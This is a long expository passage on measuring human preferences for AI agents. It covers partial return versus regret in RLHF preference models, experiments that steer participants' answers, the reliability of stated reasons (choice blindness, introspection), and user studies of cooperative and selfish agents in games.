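Partial return is the reward the agent earned during the clip. Regret adds up how much worse each action was, on average, than the best one available, so an agent that plays perfectly has zero regret even if it is unlucky. Change in expected return is the agent's expected return at the end of the clip, including what it has already earned, minus its expected return at the start, so both good and bad luck affect it. Any of the three can replace the return in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sign reversed for regret because less regret is better.

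In the delivery game, suppose a van reaches a blind junction with 8 parcels still to come under the best possible play. Three clips start there:

- **Stop.** The van waits for a gap. It delivers nothing during the clip and still has 8 parcels to come.
- **Dash.** The van drives straight across, which causes a crash one time in three. This time it gets through, delivers 1 parcel and has 8 to come. On average, dashing is worth $\tfrac23\times9=6$ parcels.
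- **Detour.** The van turns into a side street and delivers 2 parcels, but roadworks then leave it with only 5 to come.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dash | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Detour | 2 | 1 | −1 |

People can disagree without misreading anything, because judging by earnings favours the detour, judging by decisions favours the stop, and judging by the final position favours the dash.

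Someone choosing an agent to use has another reason to care about the dash, because a van that dashed once will probably dash again. Regret and change in expected return don't account for this, since both assume perfect play after the clip. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between partial return and regret that is closer to this way of judging. It assumes only that viewers understand how the game unfolds under the policy they are watching, which they may be able to learn from the clips.

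The formulas disagree much less about complete episodes. Nothing remains to be earned when an episode is over, so $V^*(s_n)$ is zero and the change in expected return is the return minus a constant for the starting state. Regret can still differ from it because of luck, but over many episodes an agent's average regret approaches $V^*(s_0)$ minus its average return. All three formulas therefore rank agents in the same order on large batches of complete episodes with the same starting states, which is an advantage over short clips. The ambiguity returns if participants see only clips from the batch.

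*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses full trajectories for a similar reason: the models give the same answer when two trajectories share a start and an end and the game involves no chance. But an answer about a whole trajectory gives little indication of which part mattered, and an answer about a batch gives even less.

### Which formula fits people's answers

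In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret as a model of preference and tested it against partial return. They illustrated the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and in the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash hasn't happened yet, but few people would prefer it.

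For the test, online workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

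Regret predicted these preferences better. Its average loss, which measures prediction error on answers held back from the fitting, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and partial return about 54%. Both probabilities are low, although Knox and colleagues had made the task harder by including many pairs on which the two formulas disagree. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

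This version of the game involved no chance, so regret and change in expected return were the same quantity with opposite signs. The results therefore don't distinguish between people rewarding good decisions and people rewarding good positions. The study also excluded people who didn't understand the game well. Judging by regret requires recognising good play, so regret may be a less accurate model of preferences among participants who are new to a game.

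### Three ways to steer the answers

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or interface design could influence which they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three interventions: displaying the computed quantities, training people to follow a formula, and changing only the question. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target formula, as reported in the 2026 journal version, and includes two follow-up experiments.

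| Intervention | Target formula | People (steered / control) | Control | Steered | Significant shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
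| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Change the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Change the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

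**Displayed scores.** One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two figures used to calculate it. The control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. The displays still had a large effect on answers, though about a quarter of answers went against the displayed quantity.

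The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups answered different mixes of questions. Pairs in which one van's episode ended early made up 21% of the control group's answers, 46% of the partial-return group's and 41% of the regret group's. With the other groups' mixes, the control group would have scored at most 65% for partial return and 67% for regret, even if it had matched the formulas on every such pair. The difference in mix alone therefore can't explain the 75% and 76% scored by the partial-return and regret groups.

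People don't always follow a displayed score. In a small robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's return above the animation, as a reference for pairs they found hard to judge. The paper shows a kind of pair where most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. It doesn't report how often this happened.

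**Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them. They then judged 50 pairs without feedback. The question also changed, so that the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group answered "which path has the highest biggest possible final score". The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The two new questions have correct answers, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of training. The results may mostly show that people can do the calculation they have just learned.

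The trained groups also differed in how much they agreed with the rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants rated the partial-return rule 4.2 on average and the regret rule 6.3.

Closer agreement with a formula didn't always make the answers more useful. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to the answers of the group trained on partial return, the resulting agents often performed poorly, probably because few of the pairs included an episode that ended early. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change which has the higher partial return. But if the van earns $1 per move instead of paying $1, the agent can earn more by never reaching the destination. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one van reached its destination early.

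**Question wording.** The third experiment compared three questions:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly towards partial return, by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect ($p=0.685$), possibly because people who were asked only for their preference already agreed with regret on about 70% of pairs, compared with 55% for partial return.

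A follow-up added chance to the game through tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so good decisions could lead to bad positions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to target change in expected return, and kept the decision-making question to target regret. Neither question moved answers significantly towards its target, but the "start with" question did move them significantly towards regret. This could be a chance result, since two questions and two formulas allow four comparisons. Or participants may have understood the question differently from the researchers, who had chosen the wordings in the earlier experiment by voting among themselves.

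**A new game.** In another follow-up, people trained in the delivery game and then answered questions about a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that regret is tiring to calculate, especially for people who have just learned two games. The regret group found it harder to focus, but its average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. A simpler explanation is that the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, close to the 75% reached after training in the original game.

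All the experiments on training and wording had nine or ten people per group, and each person judged 50 pairs. The significance tests treat each person's answers as independent, so they understate the uncertainty. In the training experiment, the researchers also removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. There is good evidence that displayed numbers and training can change answers a great deal, but the evidence about wording is much weaker.

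### What people assume about the agent's ability

People's preferences can also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short path along the edge of a cliff or a longer one that avoids it. Someone who thinks the agent is skilled may prefer the short path, while someone who thinks it is clumsy will prefer the longer one, even if both people want the same result.

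Suppose the cliff path earns 10, the longer route earns 7 and a fall loses 20. If the agent falls with probability $p$, the cliff path earns $10(1-p)-20p=10-30p$ on average, so it is the better choice only if the agent falls less than 10% of the time. A viewer who has seen one successful trip has to guess whether the agent falls that rarely.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) concludes that people's preferences can, in theory, be changed to better match what an agent can do. The researchers then collected each participant's preferences on 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. They designed the pairs to make people think about how a learning agent might behave in the same situations and what it might do after the video ended.

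Even the control group's instructions weren't neutral. They described the answers as a way to improve a self-driving car, which the researchers intended as a prompt to think less about the videos themselves and more about what a learning agent might do later. A study of finished agents needs different instructions. It should tell participants that the agents will not learn any more, because someone who expects agent A to stop crashing with practice has a good reason to choose it. (Some people also change their answers when they think they are teaching a system.)

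Batches make participants' beliefs about an agent's ability less important. A participant who reads that an agent fell in 4 of 100 trips doesn't have to guess how often it falls. Beliefs still matter for situations that the batch doesn't cover, such as driving in snow.

### Does steering measure the person or the formula?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change only how a person expresses their underlying reward function, not the function itself. Someone can value parcels and dislike crashes throughout, and base their answers on either the earnings or the decisions. They are replying to the objection that if a researcher teaches people to choose the higher score and they then do, the answers seem to reflect the training rather than people's own preferences.

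Their experiments give this reply some support. Participants had learned what every event in the game was worth, and each intervention had a specific goal. The answers of people trained on partial return fitted the regret formula less well than the control group's answers did. If training had only taught people more about the rewards, their answers should have fitted both formulas better.

The researchers supplied the reward function, which also limits how far the reply applies, because participants had no values of their own at stake. In a study of what people want from a delivery agent, nobody knows the underlying preference in advance, so nobody can check whether an intervention has changed it. The middling agreement with the partial-return rule also suggests that many participants in that group would have answered differently if they had been choosing for themselves.

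How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher fitting a reward function needs answers that suit the fitting method, and can reasonably teach people a rule. But if the aim is to learn which of two finished agents people prefer, teaching them a rule would replace the preferences the study is trying to measure. Displayed scores are harder to judge. A crash rate is a fact about the batch that participants may want to know, but a single number labelled "score" is riskier because it already includes the researcher's decision about how many parcels a crash is worth.

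Changing the question is easier to defend, because "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" are different questions, and people can answer either one honestly. The vaguer wording leaves each participant to choose a meaning, and the researcher doesn't know which one they chose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that different questions can complement each other. For example, people judging outcomes can tell us that winning a lottery is better than losing, while people judging decisions can tell us that buying the ticket was a mistake.

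Still, even rewording that should make no difference can change answers. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey included two pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, although the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. The survey covered only two pairs, and it changed the wording of the requests people were judging, not of the question. But the result is a reason to be cautious about treating any single answer as a settled preference.

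### Draft questions for the delivery game

For the original agents A and B, a study could use questions like these:

| Draft question | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| "Overall, which batch do you prefer?" | The participant's own mix of considerations |
| "Which agent delivered more parcels across all 100 episodes?" | Whether the participant understood the summary (B did, by 800 to 720) |
| "Leaving luck aside, which agent made better driving decisions?" | Perceived quality of decisions, which is close to regret |
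| "Which agent drove more safely?" | A judgement about one quality |
| "Which agent would you choose to deliver parcels in your own town?" | Willingness to use the agent, including attitudes to risk and beliefs about new situations |

A question about the final position makes sense only for clips that stop partway through an episode. One possible wording is "If an expert driver took over at the end of each clip, which van would be in the better position?" This wording is more explicit than "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which did not work as intended.

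The overall question should come first, because the narrower ones could suggest to respondents what to care about. The decision question needs clips as well as a table, because "crashed in 20 of 100 episodes" doesn't show whether the van ran red lights or other drivers ran into it.

Nobody has tested these wordings, so a pilot study should check that people understand them as intended. A good test uses a pair of agents for which the different wordings should produce different choices. Suppose agent C stops at every red light but averages 7 parcels because other drivers hit it in 10 of 100 episodes. Agent D runs red lights, avoids a crash each time by luck, and averages 8. D delivered more parcels, but C made better decisions. If most pilot participants choose D when asked about decisions, the wording needs to be revised.

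Participants also need a way to say that neither batch is better. Knox and colleagues gave people four buttons: "left", "right", "same" and "can't tell". Someone who chooses "same" has judged the batches equally good, which can be very informative. When a study is measuring how much people mind a crash, a participant who finds the safe and risky batches equally good has revealed this in a single answer. Someone who chooses "can't tell" has not reached a judgement, perhaps because the summary is confusing or leaves out something they need.

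Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped "can't tell" answers from their analysis. In the training experiment, the control group gave 27 such answers out of 500, compared with 3 from the group taught partial return and 9 from the group taught regret. People gave this answer less often when they had a definite rule to apply. In a batch study, a high rate of "can't tell" answers for one pair of agents would suggest that the table or the question needs work.

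Without "no preference" and "can't tell" options, an undecided participant has to pick a side. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 prefer B, 30 prefer A, 10 have no preference and 15 can't tell. If the last 25 have to choose and do so at random, B's share will come out at about 57%, and readers won't be able to tell from that figure that a quarter of the answers were guesses. Displaying a score makes this worse. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were told to avoid "equal" answers and were shown the return to help them decide, so their answers on the closest pairs may partly reflect that number.

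The main argument against extra options is that some people will use them to avoid thinking. A researcher can discourage this by following each such answer with "If you had to choose, which would it be?" and recording both replies. The researcher should then report all four counts, with the forced choices listed separately.

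## What the reasons people give can and cannot show

A choice between two batches is one bit of information, and people can reach the same choice in very different ways. Suppose four participants choose agent B over the original agent A and explain themselves like this:

- "B never crashes."
- "B delivers more parcels overall."
- "A crashed 80 times."
- "Someone could have been hurt in those crashes."

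The first two people relied on different metrics, so they may disagree about the safer version of A, which averages 8.55 parcels and crashes in 5% of episodes. Someone who cares only about parcels should prefer that version to B, while someone who can't accept crashes should stay with B. The third person misread a row that gave 80 finished episodes and 20 crashes. The fourth has a concern that the table doesn't cover, so the researcher may want to add a row about injuries.

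The reasons people give clearly help researchers spot misreadings and missing metrics. It is less clear that these reasons show what made someone choose, and psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s.

### Collecting reasons

An open text box is an easy way to find concerns the researcher didn't think of, but the answers take time to read. Classifying the 3,049 justifications that Milani and colleagues collected would take one person about 25 hours at half a minute each. People also leave things out, so an answer of "fewer crashes" doesn't show whether the person looked at the parcels.

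A tick list takes seconds to fill in and its answers need no classifying, but it can suggest reasons that participants didn't have. Someone who never thought about scratched cars may tick "damage to parked cars" because it sounds responsible. Participants can also rank the metrics or divide 100 points among them, which gives researchers numbers to compare with the participants' choices, though again only for metrics on the list. Interviews, like those at the end of the cancer-diagnosis study, take the most time, but the interviewer can ask what a vague answer means. A sensible plan is to use interviews or open text in the pilot, build a tick list from the answers, shuffle its order for each participant and include a "something else" box.

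Asking people for their reason after every choice means they still remember it. But someone who has just written "B never crashes" may look at the crash row first in the next question, or feel bound to be consistent. Asking once at the end does not affect the choices, but people then have to summarise many decisions from memory. One compromise is to wait until the last comparison, ask about that choice while both summaries are still on the screen, and then ask about the choices in general.

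### Coding reasons and checking them against choices

To turn written answers into data, the researcher reads a sample and drafts a codebook that lists categories, with a definition and an example for each. For the delivery game, the categories might be crashes, parcels, consistency, damage to cars, a misreading of the table, a concern the table doesn't cover, and no real reason. An answer can fall into several categories. Two coders then apply the codebook separately, without knowing which experimental group wrote which answer.

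Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so the raw percentage of agreement is misleading. Suppose they judge whether each of 50 answers mentions crashes. Both say yes to 24 answers and no to 16. Coder 1 alone says yes to another 6, and coder 2 alone to another 4. They agree on 40 answers, or 80%. But coder 1 says yes to 60% of answers and coder 2 to 56%, so two people guessing at those rates would agree on $0.60\times0.56+0.40\times0.44=51.2\%$. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

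$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.512}{1-0.512}=0.59.$$

A value of 0.59 suggests that the definition needs work. Perhaps one coder counts "B is safer" as a mention of crashes and the other doesn't. The correction matters even more for rare categories. If each coder finds three misreadings in 50 answers but only one is found by both, they agree on 92% of answers, yet kappa is 0.29. After settling the definition, the coders should test it on fresh answers, because they have already discussed the old ones. A language model can then code the rest if it agrees with the two people about as well as they agree with each other.

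The last step is to compare what people say with what they chose. Suppose a participant's choices imply that one more percentage point of crashes is as bad as an average of 0.2 fewer parcels. Which metric mattered more depends on how much the batches differed. If crash rates ranged over 20 points and the average number of parcels ranged over 2, crashes could change a batch's score by the equivalent of 4 parcels, twice as much as the parcel average could. If crash rates ranged over only 5 points, crashes could change the score by the equivalent of 1 parcel. The same person could truthfully write "mostly crashes" in the first study and "mostly parcels" in the second. The researcher should therefore multiply each weight by the range of its metric before deciding that a stated reason is wrong.

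### Reasons in studies of AI agents

Interviews sometimes reveal that people judged by a standard the researcher hadn't considered. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of two agents, a medic and an engineer, in a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms. The agents might explore every room first, or stop to clear rubble and rescue victims as they found them. A language model explained their moves using either a decision tree that imitated the agent or raw records of what the agent had observed and done. The 29 participants, mostly university students, tried to predict the agent's next move and said which explanations they found more helpful.

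The odds of a correct prediction were at least 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with those based on raw records, yet participants showed no significant preference between the two ($p=0.28$). In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's current strategy but liked it as much or more because it could be right for an agent with another strategy. The ratings alone would not have shown that these participants had noticed the mismatch. A batch study could have the same problem if participants judge what an agent might do in another town instead of what it did in the recorded episodes.

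The data are too limited to support Zhang, Guo and colleagues' further conclusion that people can't reliably detect false statements in explanations. They based it on finding no significant relationship between the errors participants marked and the real ones. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with anything from no skill to considerable skill.

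In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how much people's written instructions and their choices convey about their preferences. They analysed data from 267 US adults, who first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices, and finally made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another copy the instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each predicted correctly. Participants had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly because a bonus depended on one randomly drawn lottery that either they or an agent had picked.

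| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions the model wrote from those choices | 73% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. The written instructions improved accuracy about two thirds as much as the choices did. But two choices from the harder questions, or from those designed to reveal Allais-type reversals, were enough to match the instructions. Two choices from easy questions, which nearly everyone answers the same way, raised accuracy only to 68%.

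The last row of the table suggests that the problem is how people write, not the use of text. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239. People whose choices showed more Allais-type reversals were harder to predict in general, and especially from what they wrote. Each additional reversal went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 for predictions from choices.

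These are averages, and results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Participants also had to pick which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Participants' instructions described general preferences, and participants could look back at their earlier choices while writing them, so an instruction is not quite the same as a reason for a single choice. Still, the result suggests that a researcher who only wants to predict preferences should ask for two more comparisons between closely matched batches before asking for a written paragraph. The paragraph is more useful for finding misreadings and missing metrics.

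Giving a language model both choices and instructions doesn't settle which it should rely on when they support different predictions. In those cases, Claude's predictions matched the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched them 49% of the time.

### How well people know why they chose

Much of the distrust of stated reasons goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of stockings and explain the choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

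In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

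Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices. They work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, and are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had largely picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often reasons are wrong in general. (They added that their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants'.)

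Position could affect people's choices in a batch study too. If B is always on the right, some people may choose it partly for that reason but give crashes as their reason. Careful coding of their answers wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could detect it by randomising which side B appears on and comparing how often people choose it on each side.

Some philosophers think the stockings study shows less than people claim. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper may know that she chose the pair that seemed softest without knowing that its position made it seem so. Similarly, a participant may correctly report comparing crash rates without knowing that they did so because crashes came first in the table.

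Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a test that looks much more like a batch study. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as relying on a single attribute, and correlated these estimates with the ratings. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. For homes, 147 decision scientists predicted 0.44 on average. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to get, but the others still averaged 0.75 and 0.82 in the two studies.

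Morris and colleagues then showed each participant's choices to a stranger, who could earn a bonus for estimating the weights accurately. The strangers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. If people only worked out plausible causes for their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed, the strangers should have done about as well. People therefore seem to have some private knowledge of how they choose.

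The two sets of findings are compatible, because the studies asked about different influences. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that everyone could see, not about position or wording, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A batch table also shows its metrics, so participants' reports of how much each one counted should often be roughly right. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no personal trait the researchers measured predicted it. A researcher therefore has to check each participant's reasons against that participant's choices.

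### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when their answers in a later interview were included. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*.

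Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations given after a swap mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so they can't have described the original choice. Others mentioned features that only the original face had, which suggests that people were still giving their real reason for choosing it.

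Later experiments found the effect well beyond faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* found it in choices about investments and pensions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested it on the kind of comparison that AI companies use to train chatbots. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One person compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly said Lucifer was a planet.

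Wu sorted the explanations by whether they matched the swapped answer, matched the original or were too vague to tell. A batch study could use the same three categories to find recording errors. If the database records that someone chose A, a batch with crashes, and the reason given is "no crashes", the software may have mixed up the buttons, even if the participant didn't complain.

The 91% figure probably overstates how easily people would accept a swap in a batch study. Wu's explanation page showed only one answer and no A or B label, so participants had to rely on memory. They agreed with the existing quality labels on only 56% of pairs, so many of their preferences were probably weak. Nine participants noticed the manipulation but reported no swaps during the task, describing it only in a questionnaire afterwards. People also resist swaps more when they care about the subject. Wu cites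 earlier work on moral and political attitudes in which participants noticed 33% to 50% of swaps. Keeping both tables on the screen, with the chosen one marked, should make the reasons people give more reliable.

### When giving a reason changes the choice

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. A random half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies. Everyone then chose a poster to take home. In the group that hadn't given reasons, 20 of 21 students (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the group that had. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons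 were less satisfied with their posters than the others ($p=0.02$).

Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easiest to put into words, which shifts their preference for a while before the original one returns. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had already found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jams, and Wilson and colleagues report a similar result for college courses. But they concede that disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't necessarily a mistake. The poster study is more convincing because it measured the students' own later satisfaction, although it was small.

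None of these experiments involved agents, but the explanation suggests that asking for reasons could push people towards agents that do well on countable metrics. Someone watching clips may feel uneasy about a van that drives jerkily but find "20 crashes" much easier to write as a reason. The effect should be smaller when participants see only a table, which is already in words and numbers. Wilson and colleagues expect the largest changes among people who know little about the subject, and most participants in a batch study will be new to the game.

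The researcher should therefore ask a random half of the participants for reasons and compare the two halves' choices. The half that gives no reasons provides the main estimate of how many people prefer each batch. With 200 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 10 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect a shift the size of the one in the poster study, but not a shift of 3 or 4 points.

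The best first use of the reasons is to check whether participants understood what they were shown. "A crashed 80 times" is wrong whether or not it drove the participant's choice, and if many people write it, the researcher should redesign the row. Finding out whether a reason caused the choice takes an experiment. If many participants who chose A say they did so because B damaged parked cars, the researcher can leave out the row on parked cars for a random half of a new sample and check whether a smaller share of that half chooses A.

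## Preferences of people who have played with the agents

Most participants in the studies described so far judged agents by watching clips or reading tables. People who play with an agent also find out whether it helps them or gets in their way, so their preferences can depend on things that a table of outcomes leaves out.

### A game in which partners can take each other's coins

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a game called Coins. Two players, each with their own colour, walk around a small room and pick up coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player collects only their own colour, although either can gain a point by taking the other's coin.

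The researchers trained two selfish agents to maximise their own points and two cooperative agents to weigh their partner's points equally with their own. One agent of each kind was steady, and the other was unsteady because the program replaced about half of its actions with random ones.

In the first experiment, 101 online participants played 12 one-minute episodes and earned 10 cents per point. They rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each partner seemed, and after every second episode they said which of the last two partners they preferred. The second experiment, with 99 people, added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In both experiments, people preferred the cooperative agents to the selfish ones. They also preferred the unsteady selfish agent to the steady one, which makes sense because a selfish agent that often moves at random is worse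 at taking coins.

The first two experiments measured stated preferences, while the third measured a revealed preference, which is a choice with consequences for the person who makes it. In the third, 301 people each played one episode with one agent, then chose whether to play another paid episode with the same agent or alone.

The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted the answers, on a scale from 0 (no better than ignoring the information) to 1 (perfectly). The last column uses a different formula, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

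| Information used | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents they played with | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Their ratings of warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Warmth was the strongest predictor of which agents people preferred. In a model that included both the ratings and the score, a rise of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 3.0, 5.6 and 2.3 in the three experiments, while the same rise in score multiplied them by 2.1, 1.5 and 1.5. Agents that seemed more competent were slightly less popular in the first two experiments, and competence made no significant difference in the third.

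The comparison is probably biased in favour of the ratings. Participants saw only the last three coins collected, not a running score, so they had to guess how well they had done. They also rated each agent shortly before giving their preference, and someone who liked an agent may have rated it as warm for that reason.

The middle row of the table is the most useful for a batch study. A table of outcomes gives every reader the same figures, so it can't predict players' preferences better than knowing which agents they played with. Knowing only the agents predicted preferences about four fifths as well as the ratings did. An outcome table could therefore capture much of what matters to players if it had the right rows, such as how often an agent takes its partner's coins.

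Some participants had reactions that would be hard to quantify. One wrote about a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Others felt guilty about taking coins from a cooperative agent that didn't retaliate.

McKee and colleagues conclude that stated and revealed preferences correspond closely, because warmth predicted both. This supports asking people for their preferences, which is easier than letting them choose a partner. But no participant both stated a preference and chose a partner, and the two tasks offered different alternatives. Someone can prefer a cooperative agent to a selfish one and still prefer to play alone. In the third experiment, participants gained 3 points from a coin they picked up themselves and at most 2 from one their partner picked up, so a quick player would probably have earned more alone. People who chose a warm partner may have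 valued the company, or they may not have realised that they could earn more alone.

### A teammate that took people's targets

In Coins, an agent can gain at its partner's expense. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar conflict in a game where both players shared the goal of a high team score. A person and an agent moved around a circular arena and intercepted moving targets worth up to 15 points each. The screen showed the team's score and each player's.

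The analysis covered 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, first with one limit on the number of targets (5 or 15) and then with the other. After each pair of rounds they rated both agents, chose the one they preferred to play with and explained why. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the others.

| Agent | How it picked targets | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
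|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no account of the human | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoided targets the human was about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, and stayed in the half of the arena away from the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, and paused between targets to match the human's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, and took the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

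The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself but was by far the least popular. With few targets, its teams had the highest scores, closely followed by Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Choosing Omit over Ignorant therefore lowered the team's score little, if at all. With few targets, Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent even though choosing it meant a lower team score.

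Neither the person's score nor the agent's clearly predicted which agent the person chose. People tended to reject agents whose scores were very different from their own, especially agents that outscored them. When targets were scarce, they also tended to reject agents that intercepted targets the person was already pursuing. One participant praised an agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

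Mayer and colleagues conclude that people like teammates that let them contribute meaningfully. The evidence for this is indirect, and weaker than the evidence that people dislike having their targets taken. The Ignorant agent outscored people and also took the most targets from them, so they may have been bothered by losing targets rather than by the unequal scores. Slowing an agent to a human pace should have helped people contribute, yet they chose the Delay agent only about half the time. Agreement with the statement "I contributed more to the team's performance" didn't clearly predict choices either, though people can feel useful without contributing more than their partner.

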